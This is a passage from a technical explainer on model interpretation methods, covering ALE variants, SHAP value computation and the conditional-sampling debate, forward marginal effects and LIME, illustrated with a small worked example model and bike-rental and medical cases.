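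The case for going back to PD is weaker, and Grömping's own experiments provide some of the evidence against it. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases from the function above at each correlation and fitted two random forests that differed in one setting. At a correlation of −0.9, both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. But over a grid that included the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified regression. For the worse forest, the PD curve for x2 was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose at roughly the true rate in the middle of the range and went wrong only towards the edges. Grömping concedes that ALE's flaw seems less pronounced in models like these, but is not confident that the curve always estimates something reasonable.

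Grömping's alternative is a stratified PD plot. The analyst sorts the observations into groups by the correlated feature, averages the ICE curves within each group, and draws each average only over the plotted feature's range in that group. Grömping tried this on a random forest predicting the fuel economy of 392 car models, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Predicted miles per gallon fell steeply with displacement among the least powerful fifth of cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. The method requires the analyst to know which feature to group by, and with several correlated features one grouping may not be enough.

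Recent guidance mostly favours ALE. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends PD and ICE for independent inputs and ALE as the robust alternative for correlated ones. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against PD when features are highly correlated, and suggests stratifying PD plots by a second feature to check for interactions. *TWICE* prints both PD and ALE curves, which is probably the most sensible approach. If the curves agree, neither extrapolation nor Grömping's problem is likely to be large. If they differ, the next step is to check the ICE curves.

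### Choosing the intervals

The analyst must choose the number of intervals and their boundaries. Narrower intervals reduce the extrapolation that ALE is supposed to avoid, because they keep the feature closer to its real value for each observation. But they also contain fewer observations, so the averages are noisier.

Apley puts the interval boundaries at quantiles, so that every interval holds about the same number of observations. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a study of rule-based prediction models, does the same with 20 intervals per feature. Categories such as occupation have no natural order, so the analyst must also choose an order before accumulating effects across them.

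In a tiny data set, the rule for boundary cases can affect the result. If an observation on a boundary is instead assigned to the interval on its right, the difference for the interval from 1 to 2 comes from B rather than C. It is then 1 instead of 2, and the accumulated curve becomes 0, 3, 4, 4. With thousands of observations and narrow intervals, the rule hardly matters.

### Slopes instead of differences

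*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) introduces Differential ALE, which takes the slope of the prediction function at each observation's actual values instead of moving the observations. It averages the slopes within an interval and multiplies by the interval's width. Neural-network software can compute the slopes for all features in a single pass, and the analyst can then change the intervals without running the model again. With 100,000 observations, 100 features and a six-layer network, ordinary ALE took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds.

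The accuracy test compared DALE with ordinary ALE on a function that varies mildly near the data and wildly elsewhere. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line at the mean would score 1. Ordinary ALE had an error of 22 with two intervals and 0.78 with five, while DALE's error stayed at or below 0.1 when intervals were few and wide. With 50 intervals, the two methods gave practically the same curve, which was wrong because each interval contained too few observations.

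The pattern was similar for a neural network trained on hourly bike rentals. Gkolemis and colleagues used the hour-of-day curve computed with 200 intervals as their reference. With 25 intervals, the error was 0.79 for ordinary ALE but only 0.03 for DALE. The number of intervals made little difference for the other features, whose effects change slowly. All these tests used intervals of equal width, so the errors for ordinary ALE may not apply to the quantile intervals that Apley recommends.

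Like d-ICE, DALE needs useful slopes, which tree-based models don't have. It is also biased when the function bends within an interval. In the small model, the slopes are 4, 2, 1 and −1 for A, B, C and D, so with the same intervals as before, the accumulated curve is 0, 3, 4, 3. The final drop from 4 to 3 is an error, because D's prediction is the same at x1 = 2 and x1 = 3. The slope falls from +1 to −1 between those points, but DALE uses only the slope at D, which is −1.

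### Letting the data choose the intervals

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) uses the same slopes but lets an algorithm choose intervals of varying width. The algorithm looks for the division in which slopes vary least within each interval, gives a small bonus to intervals with many observations, and by default requires at least 5% of the data in each. This produces one wide interval with a stable average where the effect is constant, and several narrow intervals where it changes quickly.

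In one simulation, the true effect rose until x1 = 0.25, fell until 0.5 and was flat after that, and RHALE's algorithm found exactly those three intervals. In another, with slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 on successive stretches, it estimated the effects from 500 observations better than any number of equal intervals did. For California house prices, the true effect is unknown, so the curve from all 15,639 training cases served as a stand-in. Using random samples of 1,000 cases, RHALE came close to the best equal-width result without a search over the number of intervals.

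RHALE also shows how much the slopes vary around their average. Gkolemis and colleagues apply it to Goldstein and colleagues' simulation with opposite slopes, where an ordinary ALE curve is as flat as the PD curve. RHALE draws the same flat line with a wide band around it, and a plot of the individual slopes has one cluster at −5 and another at +5. For the house-price model, the plots indicate that predicted prices fall with latitude and rise with median income in nearly all districts, though the latitude effect varies more in strength.

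The band shows how much slopes differ between observations, but not how an observation's slope would change across the feature's range, because each observation contributes its slope to only one interval. If two neighbouring intervals both contain a steep group and a flat group, the plot can't show whether an observation from the steep group would stay steep in the next interval.

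## Dividing one prediction among its features: SHAP

ICE, PD and ALE curves each follow one feature across its range. A doctor who asks why a patient's predicted risk is 18% when the average is 10% needs the 8 extra points divided among all of the patient's features. SHAP divides them using the Shapley value, a formula Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and the average.

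The small model predicts 6 for observation C (x1 = 2, x2 = 1) and 3.75 on average, so SHAP divides the difference of 2.25 between x1 and x2.

### From subsets to shares

SHAP first computes a value for every subset of C's features, equal to the average prediction when only those features are known. It keeps C's values for the known features, fills in the others from each of the four observations in turn, and averages the resulting predictions.

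| Known about C | Predictions | Subset value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 3, 6, 6 | 3.75 |
| x1 = 2 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 |
| x2 = 1 | 0, 4, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The 5 is also the height of the PD curve at x1 = 2, because the calculation is the same.

We now reveal the features one at a time. If x1 comes first, it raises the value from 3.75 to 5, a contribution of 1.25, and x2 then adds 1. If x2 comes first, it adds only 0.25, and x1 then adds 2. The order matters because the features interact, so x1 = 2 adds more once x2 is known to be 1. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contributions over both. The share of x1 is (1.25 + 2)/2 = 1.625 and the share of x2 is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, which add up to 2.25.

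For p features, with v(S) for the value of subset S, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all p! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features there are six orders. Feature j comes first in two of them and last in two, so those contributions have a weight of 1/3 each. The two subsets containing one other feature have a weight of 1/6 each.

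Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, get the same shares another way. They compute what each feature contributes alone and treat the remainder as interaction, which they split equally among the features involved. For C, the features contribute 1.25 and 0.25 alone, leaving 0.75 of the 2.25 as interaction. Adding half of that to each feature's contribution gives 1.625 and 0.625 again.

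The same calculation for the other observations gives these shares:

| Observation | Prediction minus 3.75 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.75 | −3.125 | −0.625 |
| B | −0.75 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| C | 2.25 | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| D | 2.25 | 1.375 | 0.875 |

C and D have the same prediction but different shares, because D lies past the function's peak in x1 and its x2 contributes more.

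### What the shares add up to

The shares always sum to the prediction minus the baseline average, so SHAP explains why a prediction is as high or low as it is. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a largely negative result on whether the shares also predict the effect of changing a feature.

The explanation of a prediction depends on the baseline used for comparison. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, illustrate this with a model that predicts the probability that a driver will crash. Shapley values explain the difference between a driver's predicted probability and the mean over everyone with a licence, whereas LIME's values explain the difference from the mean over similar drivers. A reckless driver could therefore have large SHAP values but small LIME values, because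 the similar drivers are also reckless.

Many divisions sum to the right total, including one that gives everything to x1, so Shapley's original argument adds three conditions. Features that contribute equally to every subset get equal shares, a feature that never changes a subset's value gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions.

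Lundberg and Lee prove a similar uniqueness result from different conditions. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset. This is a sensible requirement for a method that compares models.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the Shapley value to individual predictions. Their earlier method retrained the classifier on each subset of features, but the 2010 version fills in the values of the missing features instead, so it needs only one trained model. In their later paper, they added an average contribution for each feature value and an importance score for each feature. They also tested the explanations on 122 students, whose understanding of the models seemed to improve.

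Lundberg and Lee called their first version "expectation Shapley values" in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and presented it as an extension of that earlier work. The 2017 paper showed that six existing methods, including LIME, describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and it introduced a faster approximation.

The uniqueness results specify how to turn subset values into shares, but not how to get subset values from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that one model can therefore have many different Shapley values.

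### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The figures above come from independent sampling, which takes the missing values from any observation, whatever the known values are. Papers also call this approach "marginal" or "interventional". ("Marginal" has nothing to do with marginal effects here.)

The alternative, called the "conditional" or "observational" approach, fills in missing values only from observations that match the known ones. Only C has x1 = 2, so knowing x1 gives a subset value of 6. C and D both have x2 = 1 and a prediction of 6, so knowing x2 also gives 6. Whichever feature comes first now gets the whole 2.25, and the other gets zero. C therefore gets 1.125 for each feature, instead of 1.625 and 0.625. D also gets 1.125 for each, so the two explanations no longer differ.

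*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to show that conditioning moves credit between correlated features. The model is f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the case has a value of 1 for all three. Independent sampling gives shares of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, conditioning gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.8 the last two shares are 2.4 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

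*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists these two options and a third, which takes all missing values from a single reference case. If A is the reference for C, the shares are 5 for x1 and 1 for x2, which sum to 6, the difference between the predictions for C and A. This option suits questions about why two particular patients have different predictions.

A smaller choice within independent sampling is whether to take all the missing values from the same row or draw each one separately. The table above takes them from the same row, so the baseline is the true average prediction. The algorithm in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later paper assumes that all features vary independently. In the small model, that would mean averaging over all eight combinations of values, for a baseline of 3.25 instead of 3.75.

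### The dispute over conditioning

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional expectations, but assume independent features to make the calculation manageable. Other researchers disagree about whether sampling features independently is a flaw in the software or an improvement on the definition.

Aas and colleagues consider it a flaw to assume that features are independent. A subset value should be the best estimate of the prediction given the known features, and someone who knows a patient's weight also knows something about her blood pressure. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. They therefore extended Lundberg and Lee's approximation to estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones.

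Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against "improving" SHAP in this way. They distinguish the patient from the numbers entered into the model. A patient's weight may affect their blood pressure, but one can change the weight entered into the model, leave the blood pressure entry as it was, and still get a prediction. They therefore measure the effect of setting an input by averaging the model's predictions over the usual distribution of the other inputs, which is what independent sampling does.

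They support this with a model that returns x1 and doesn't use x2. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a case where both are 1, conditioning gives x2 a share of 0.25, half of the total, while independent sampling gives it zero.

The same thing happens in the small model if we remove the product, leaving f = 4·x1 − x1². C's prediction is then 4 and the average is 2.5. Independent sampling gives x1 the whole difference of 1.5, while conditioning gives it only 1 and assigns 0.5 to x2, which no longer appears in the formula.

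The usual objection to independent sampling is that it relies on impossible cases, which can greatly affect the shares. The second model from the discussion of PD predicts 6 instead of 3 at the missing combination x1 = 3, x2 = 0. Switching to that model changes D's shares from 1.375 and 0.875 to 2.125 and 0.125, although D's prediction stays the same. Conditioning gives each feature 1.125 in both models because it never uses that combination.

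Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the goal is to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they test each case. To test the "true to the model" case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent sampling.

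That result is less impressive than it sounds, because independent SHAP ranks features by the same quantity that the experiment measures. In a model that is linear in the log-odds, a feature's independent SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The experiment does show that conditioning can direct an applicant's attention to features that make little difference to the bank's model.

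For the second case, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent SHAP values, because conditioning gives some credit to genes that the lasso dropped. But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, gave a similar spread of credit with independent sampling. A biologist can therefore reduce much of the problem through the choice of model.

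Conditioning may also help to detect bias. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people without using body-mass index. Conditioning still assigned body-mass index a share of the prediction, because it correlates with features that the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could look in the same way for a sensitive feature that a developer left out of the model but that still affects predictions through other features. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple check of correlations might reveal this too. Adding body-mass index to the features being explained also shrank the other features' shares, which is awkward because the model had not changed.

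Chen and colleagues are probably right that no single choice suits every purpose. For the doctor who wants to know why this model returned 18%, independent sampling seems the better default, because it never assigns a share to a feature that the model doesn't use. She should trust it less if the features are strongly correlated and the model is flexible, since the shares may then reflect predictions for patients who couldn't exist.

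*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of subset values a source of controversy, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. They don't take a side, but propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions. For C, reporting only "1.625 and 0.625" omits the reference data and the method of filling in missing features, either of which could change the numbers.

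### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature, with a dot for each observation. The horizontal axis gives the feature's value and the vertical axis its SHAP value. Herbinger and colleagues credit the plot to a 2020 paper by Lundberg and co-authors, who proposed it as an alternative to PD. For x1 in the small model, the dots have SHAP values of −3.125, 0.125, 1.625 and 1.375.

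If the model is additive, these dots lie exactly on the centred PD curve, as long as the shares come from independent sampling. Suppose the prediction is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … . While feature j is missing, it contributes its average, E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. Once it is known, it contributes fⱼ(xⱼ). The other terms stay the same, so every order gives the same contribution:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

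In an additive model, the PD curve for feature j is fⱼ plus the averages of all the other terms. Subtracting the curve's mean over the observations removes those averages and leaves fⱼ minus its mean, which is also the SHAP value. In the small model without its product, the PD curve for x1 is 0, 3, 4 and 3, with a mean of 2.5, so the centred curve and the SHAP values are both −2.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. With conditioning, the two no longer match, because C's share is 1 instead of 1.5.

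With the product back in the model, the two differ slightly:

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of x1 | −3.125 | 0.125 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| Centred PD curve | −3.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later paper explains that a weaker link between SHAP and PD remains when features interact. If the features are independent, the SHAP values at a given feature value average to the PD curve's height there minus the average prediction. The individual dots scatter around that average because the cases differ in their other features. In the small model, x1 and x2 are correlated, so even this weaker link doesn't hold.

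The vertical scatter therefore indicates interactions, much like ICE curves with different shapes, and colouring by a second feature can help here too. But the scatter understates the interaction, because each feature gets only half of it if two features interact, or a third if three do. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises by 3 per unit of x1 when x3 is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. The PD curves for the two groups had slopes close to 3 and −3, while the slopes in the SHAP dependence plot were half as steep.

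Extrapolation can also be hard to see in the plot when features are correlated. Herbinger and colleagues caution that with independent sampling, the predictions behind each dot can come from regions without data. The plot doesn't show this because every dot sits at a feature value that an observation really has, so no visible curve runs into an empty region.

### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation needs a value for each of the 2^p subsets of p features, which means 4 values for two features, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Each value is an average over many predictions. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids this kind of growth for models in general. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features.

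Linear models are an exception, because with independent sampling each share follows directly from the coefficient and the feature's mean.

For other models, Štrumbelj and Kononenko replace the full calculation with random draws. To estimate the share of feature j for one case:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random row from the reference data.
2. Build a row that takes feature j and everything before it in the order from the case, and the rest from the random row.
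3. Build a second row that is identical except that feature j also comes from the random row.
4. Subtract the second row's prediction from the first's.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

For C and x1 there are only eight possible draws, two orders for each of four rows. The differences are 4 and 6 with row A, 1 and 2 with row B, and 0 in the other four draws, so the exact share is their average, 13/8 = 1.625. The average of 100 random draws would have a standard error of about 0.21, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 10,000 draws. With 1,000 draws for each of 30 features, one explanation requires 60,000 model calls. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reduce this work by giving more draws to the features whose differences vary most.

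Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the shares together. It treats each subset as a row in a regression, with a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every missing one, and the subset value as the outcome. The coefficients are the Shapley values if a subset of s features has the weight

(p − 1) / [ C(p, s) · s · (p − s) ]

where C(p, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full one, which forces the shares to sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight, so a sample that favours them can stand in for the full set. Lundberg and Lee found that this needs fewer model calls than random orders for similar accuracy. It can still be slow: 2,000 subsets with 100 reference rows each means 200,000 predictions to explain one case. Part of the regression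 depends only on which subsets are in the sample, so Aas and colleagues reuse it for every further case.

Faster versions of SHAP exist for particular kinds of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP, TreeSHAP for tree-based models and DeepSHAP for neural networks. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees instead of calling the model repeatedly. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case belongs to. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the subsets at once as it descends, so the work grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth, rather than doubling with each extra feature. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 400,000 simple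 steps.

Those branch weights capture only part of the dependence between features, so this version of Tree SHAP matches neither independent sampling nor conditioning. Aas and colleagues found that its estimates of conditional values can be very inaccurate. Janzing and colleagues report that the developers of the SHAP software have since changed its tree explainer to sample missing features independently. Two analysts who report "Tree SHAP values" for the same forest may therefore have computed different quantities.

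## Measuring a change directly: derivatives and forward marginal effects

A patient can find out how losing 5 kg would change her predicted risk by running the model twice, once with her current weight and once with 5 kg less. Statisticians have long done this with regression models, and they call the difference between the two predictions a marginal effect. Many also use the term for the slope of the prediction function at her current weight. The two quantities can differ a lot when the function is curved.

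### Marginal effects in applied statistics

Marginal effects turn regression coefficients into units that readers understand. *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions* (Williams, 2012) demonstrates this with a logistic regression for diabetes, based on US survey data from 10,335 people. Each extra year of age adds about 0.059 to the log-odds of diabetes, but few people can tell from this coefficient how much ageing raises the risk. Williams therefore sets race and sex to their sample averages and computes a predicted risk of 0.6% at age 20 and 11.0% at age 70.

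Users of the statistics program Stata call these figures adjusted predictions. They measure prediction levels, and the difference between two of them is a marginal effect. With age and sex at their averages, the predicted risk is 5.85% for Black respondents and 2.94% for everyone else, so the marginal effect of race is 2.91 percentage points.

In a logistic regression, the size of a marginal effect depends on the person. Researchers can compute it for each person in the data and take the mean, which gives the average marginal effect (AME). They can also compute it once for an artificial person with average values, or for a person whose characteristics they choose, such as a 70-year-old woman. The artificial person with average values in Williams's survey is 47.6 years old, 52.5% female and 10.5% Black.

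Some columns of a data set are calculated from others, so they have to change together. Williams adds age squared to the model and calculates the predicted risk for a 70-year-old. Stata's older command for adjusted predictions sets age to 70 but leaves age squared at its sample mean of 2,559 instead of 4,900, which gives a predicted risk of 37.3% instead of 10.3%. The same mistake can happen with machine-learning data. If the patient's record contains both weight and body-mass index, subtracting 5 kg from the weight alone leaves a body-mass index that doesn't match it.

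### Slope or difference

For a numerical feature, most researchers define the marginal effect as a derivative. With xⱼ for the feature's current value and c for the values of all the other features, the derivative marginal effect is

DME = ∂f(xⱼ, c)/∂xⱼ

It is a rate, such as percentage points of risk per kilogram. The other definition uses a step size h, which is −5 for the patient:

FME(h) = f(xⱼ + h, c) − f(xⱼ, c)

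This is the forward marginal effect, and it has the same unit as the prediction. The name comes from Scholbeck and colleagues, but the quantity is older. Mize, Doan and Long (2019), who developed tests for comparing marginal effects between models, call it a discrete change.

Gelman and Pardoe (2007) divide the difference in predictions by the step size and call the result the predictive effect. Moving observation A of the small model from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2 raises its prediction from 0 to 4, so the FME is 4 and the predictive effect is 2 per unit. As the step shrinks, the predictive effect approaches the slope, which is 4 at A. They also average the predictive effect over feature values and over possible values of the model's parameters.

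A categorical feature such as weather has no slope, so researchers have to measure its effect as a difference between predictions. They traditionally choose a reference category, set every observation to it, and record how the prediction changes when they switch to each of the other categories. The output in a Stata workshop log from Bowling Green State University (2019) includes a note that effects for categories are changes from the reference category.

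Scholbeck and colleagues instead start from the category that each observation actually has. They choose a target category k and compute

FME(k) = f(k, c) − f(x)

where f(x) is the observation's current prediction. The effect is zero for an observation that already belongs to k. Löwe and colleagues leave such observations out of the average, because they want to describe the effect of a change and nothing changes for these.

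In the small model, x2 only takes the values 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a category. C and D already have x2 = 1, so they are left out. Setting x2 to 1 adds 0 to A's prediction and 1 to B's, for an average of 0.5. The older method, with 0 as the reference, moves all four observations from 0 to 1 and gets changes of 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.5. Both averages are correct, but only the first describes changes from the observations' actual values. With three or more categories, the older method can compare two categories that an observation doesn't belong to, such as mist and clear sky on a day when it rained.

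### Mistaking a slope for the effect of a step

Raising x1 by one unit in the small model gives these results:

| Observation | Prediction before | Prediction after | FME for x1 + 1 | Slope in x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

Someone who reads the slope as "one unit more of x1 raises the prediction by this much" would be wrong by 1 every time. For C they would expect a rise where there is none, and for D they would expect half the actual fall. (D's step ends at x1 = 4, outside the data, so a real model's answer there would be less reliable.)

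The size of the error follows from the formula. The slope is 4 − 2·x1 + x2, and expanding the square gives

FME(h) = h · slope − h²

The slope therefore overstates the prediction after the step by h², which is 1 for a step of one unit and 0.01 for a step of a tenth of a unit. The error term differs for other smooth functions, but it also becomes negligible compared with the step as the step shrinks.

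In logistic regression, the error depends on the patient's starting risk. With the earlier coefficient of 0.1 per kilogram, the slope for a patient at 50% risk is 2.5 points per kilogram. Multiplying by 5 for a 5-kilogram reduction gives a drop of 12.5 points, close to the true 12.2. For a patient at 5% risk, the same calculation gives a drop of 2.4 points, which overstates the true drop of 1.9 by about a quarter.

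Scholbeck and colleagues point out that although a slope can be computed without a step size, interpreting it requires one, because people read it as the effect of one more unit. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued for abandoning derivatives altogether, which goes too far for smooth models. An economist may want a rate, and a slope is a good approximation for small steps and takes little computation for neural networks. But the patient has named a step of 5 kg, and computing its exact effect takes only one prediction beyond the one she already has.

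### Why trees need a finite step

Derivatives don't work for tree-based models, because a decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and returns the same prediction everywhere inside a box. Suppose that, with the patient's other features held fixed, a tree predicts 14% for weights below 92 kg and 18% from 92 kg upwards. She weighs 95 kg, so the slope at her weight is zero, but losing 5 kg would take her across the split and lower her prediction by 4 percentage points. Losing 2 kg would leave her at 93 kg, where the prediction is still 18%, so zero is the correct effect for that change.

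The predictions of a random forest or boosted model change in smaller and more frequent jumps, but they are still flat between the jumps, where almost every observation lies. The slope at those observations is zero, so averaging the slopes over the data set doesn't help.

Software that estimates slopes numerically commonly takes the predictions slightly above and slightly below the current value and divides their difference by the distance between the two values. With 0.001 kg on either side, the estimate would be 4/0.002 = 2,000 points per kilogram for a patient right at the split and zero for everyone else.

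Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a tree that approximates a parabola. At x = −2.5 the tree's slope is zero, although the parabola is steep there. A step of 1 crosses a split, so the FME captures the change. They add that the spread of the FMEs across a data set can indicate how many observations crossed a jump. Choosing the step size takes some care, partly because the step has to be large enough to reach a split.

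### How the FME relates to ICE and PD

An FME is the vertical distance between two points on an observation's ICE curve. Since ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ),

ICEᵢ(xᵢ + h) − ICEᵢ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ + h, cᵢ) − f(xᵢ, cᵢ) = FMEᵢ(h)

where xᵢ is the observation's own value of the feature. This holds for every model. B's curve, for example, has a height of 3 at x1 = 1 and 4 at x1 = 2, and B's FME is 1. The slope has a similar counterpart, since the DME is the height of the observation's d-ICE curve at its own feature value.

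The averages do not match so neatly. The AME for a step h and the difference between two points on the PD curve are

AME(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ + h, cᵢ) − f(xᵢ, cᵢ)]

PD(v + h) − PD(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(v + h, cᵢ) − f(v, cᵢ)]

For the AME, every observation starts from its own value xᵢ. For the PD difference, all of them start from the same value v. The starting point doesn't matter if the function is linear in the feature, meaning that

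f(v, c) = a(c) + b(c)·v

Each bracket in both sums is then b(cᵢ)·h, so the AME equals the PD difference at any point on the curve. Scholbeck and colleagues also state this theorem, but one line of their printed proof sets the predictions equal across observations. For a linear function, only the differences are equal in the way the proof requires.

The slope b(c) may vary with the other features, so the theorem allows interactions. Without its squared term, the small model is 4·x1 + x1·x2, and the FMEs for a one-unit increase in x1 are 4, 4, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4.5. The PD curve is a straight line whose slope equals this mean, although the slope is 4 for two of the observations and 5 for the other two.

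With the squared term in the model again, the AME is (3 + 1 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The PD curve changes by 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5 over the one-unit steps that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the change now depends on where the step starts. It equals the AME only for the step from 1.5 to 2.5.

Even when the PD curve is straight, its slope can differ from the average change in prediction. Suppose the function is x²·z and the two observations are x = 1, z = −1 and x = 3, z = 1. Their ICE curves are −v² and v², which average to zero everywhere, so the PD curve is flat. But raising x by 1 changes the first prediction by −3 and the second by 7, so the AME is 2. An analyst who wants an average change should therefore average the FMEs rather than use a PD plot.

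For one observation and one numerical feature, the ICE curve contains all the information in the FME. It also covers other step sizes and shows whether the prediction rises and falls along the way. But the FME gives the patient the number she asked for, without making her find her line in a crowded plot. It also needs fewer predictions. For 1,000 patients, it needs 2,000, while ICE curves on a grid of 20 values need 20,000. And a small step from a patient's real weight is less likely to reach a region without data than a curve across the whole range of weights.

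Like differences between points on an ICE curve, FMEs don't depend on any part of the function that doesn't involve the changed feature. Adding 10·x2 to the small model would raise the predictions for C and D by 10 both before and after the step, so the FMEs for x1 would stay at 3, 1, 0 and −2.

### Bike rentals in Washington

Löwe and colleagues apply FMEs to a random forest that predicts the number of bikes rented in Washington, D.C., on each of 731 days. Its features include temperature, humidity, wind speed and type of weather. They raise each day's temperature by 5 °C and keep everything else the same. The forest then predicts 307 more rentals a day on average. This average excludes 48 days that the increase would have made hotter than any day in the data.

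The largest effect for a single day is 2,699 additional rentals, almost nine times the average. The step raised that day's temperature from 8 °C to 13 °C. Löwe and colleagues plot each FME against the day's actual temperature to show where large and small effects occur.

To find the effect of rain, Löwe and colleagues switch the weather to rain on the 710 days when it didn't rain. Predicted rentals fall by 803 on average. But the forest's training data included only 21 rainy days, so it probably contained few examples similar to many of the new combinations, such as rain on an unusually hot day. The researchers warn that switching categories can lead to extrapolation, and they didn't exclude any days here for that reason.

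*Machine Learning*, a tutorial for another R package, marginaleffects, trains a separate random forest on the same data and gets similar results. Raising the temperature by 1 °C increases predicted rentals by 57.4 on average, compared with 58.0 in Löwe and colleagues' forest. The effect of rain differs more, at −871 rentals in the tutorial and −803 in Löwe and colleagues' forest.

Most of this gap comes from the definition of the effect. The tutorial uses clear weather as the reference category and compares rain with clear weather on all 731 days. Löwe and colleagues start from the actual weather, which was clear on 463 of the 710 days and misty on the other 247. Mist already lowers predicted rentals by 291 compared with clear weather, so a change to rain lowers the prediction less on misty days. Subtracting 291 from the drop on misty days and averaging over the 710 days gives about −769,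 so the definition can account for a gap of this size. This figure is approximate because effects vary between days and the forests differ.

The single number from the older method can hide how the effect differs between holidays and ordinary days. Löwe and colleagues' forest predicts 196 more rentals on average when the 21 holidays become ordinary days, and 133 fewer when the 710 ordinary days become holidays. The tutorial reports one difference of 135 between ordinary days and holidays, which is almost exactly the average of 196 and 133 weighted by their numbers of days. A rental company that wants to know how much business it loses on actual holidays needs the 196, which has little weight in that average.

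### LIME's local slopes

LIME also produces numbers that resemble marginal effects. To explain one prediction, it works as follows:

1. Generate artificial observations and ask the model for their predictions.
2. Give each one a weight that depends on its distance from the observation of interest. A setting called the kernel width determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted predictions.
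4. Read its coefficients as the local effects of the features.

The coefficients are slopes of the simple model, and their signs can differ from those of the original model's slopes. A one-feature version of the method shows how this happens for observation D. With x2 held at 1, artificial observations at x1 = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have predictions of 0, 4, 6 and 6. If all four have equal weight, the best straight line rises by 2 per unit. If the weight halves with each unit of distance from D, the line rises by 1.44 per unit. If only the two nearest points are used, the line is flat. But the original function has a slope of −1 at D, and increasing x1 by 1 lowers the prediction by 2.

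Scholbeck and colleagues discuss an example from Molnar's textbook in which the same thing happens with LIME itself. At the observation, x = 1.6, the prediction falls as x increases. With kernel widths of 0.75 and 2, LIME's line indicates no effect or a positive one. A reader can't tell from the line that it is too coarse for this stretch of the curve.

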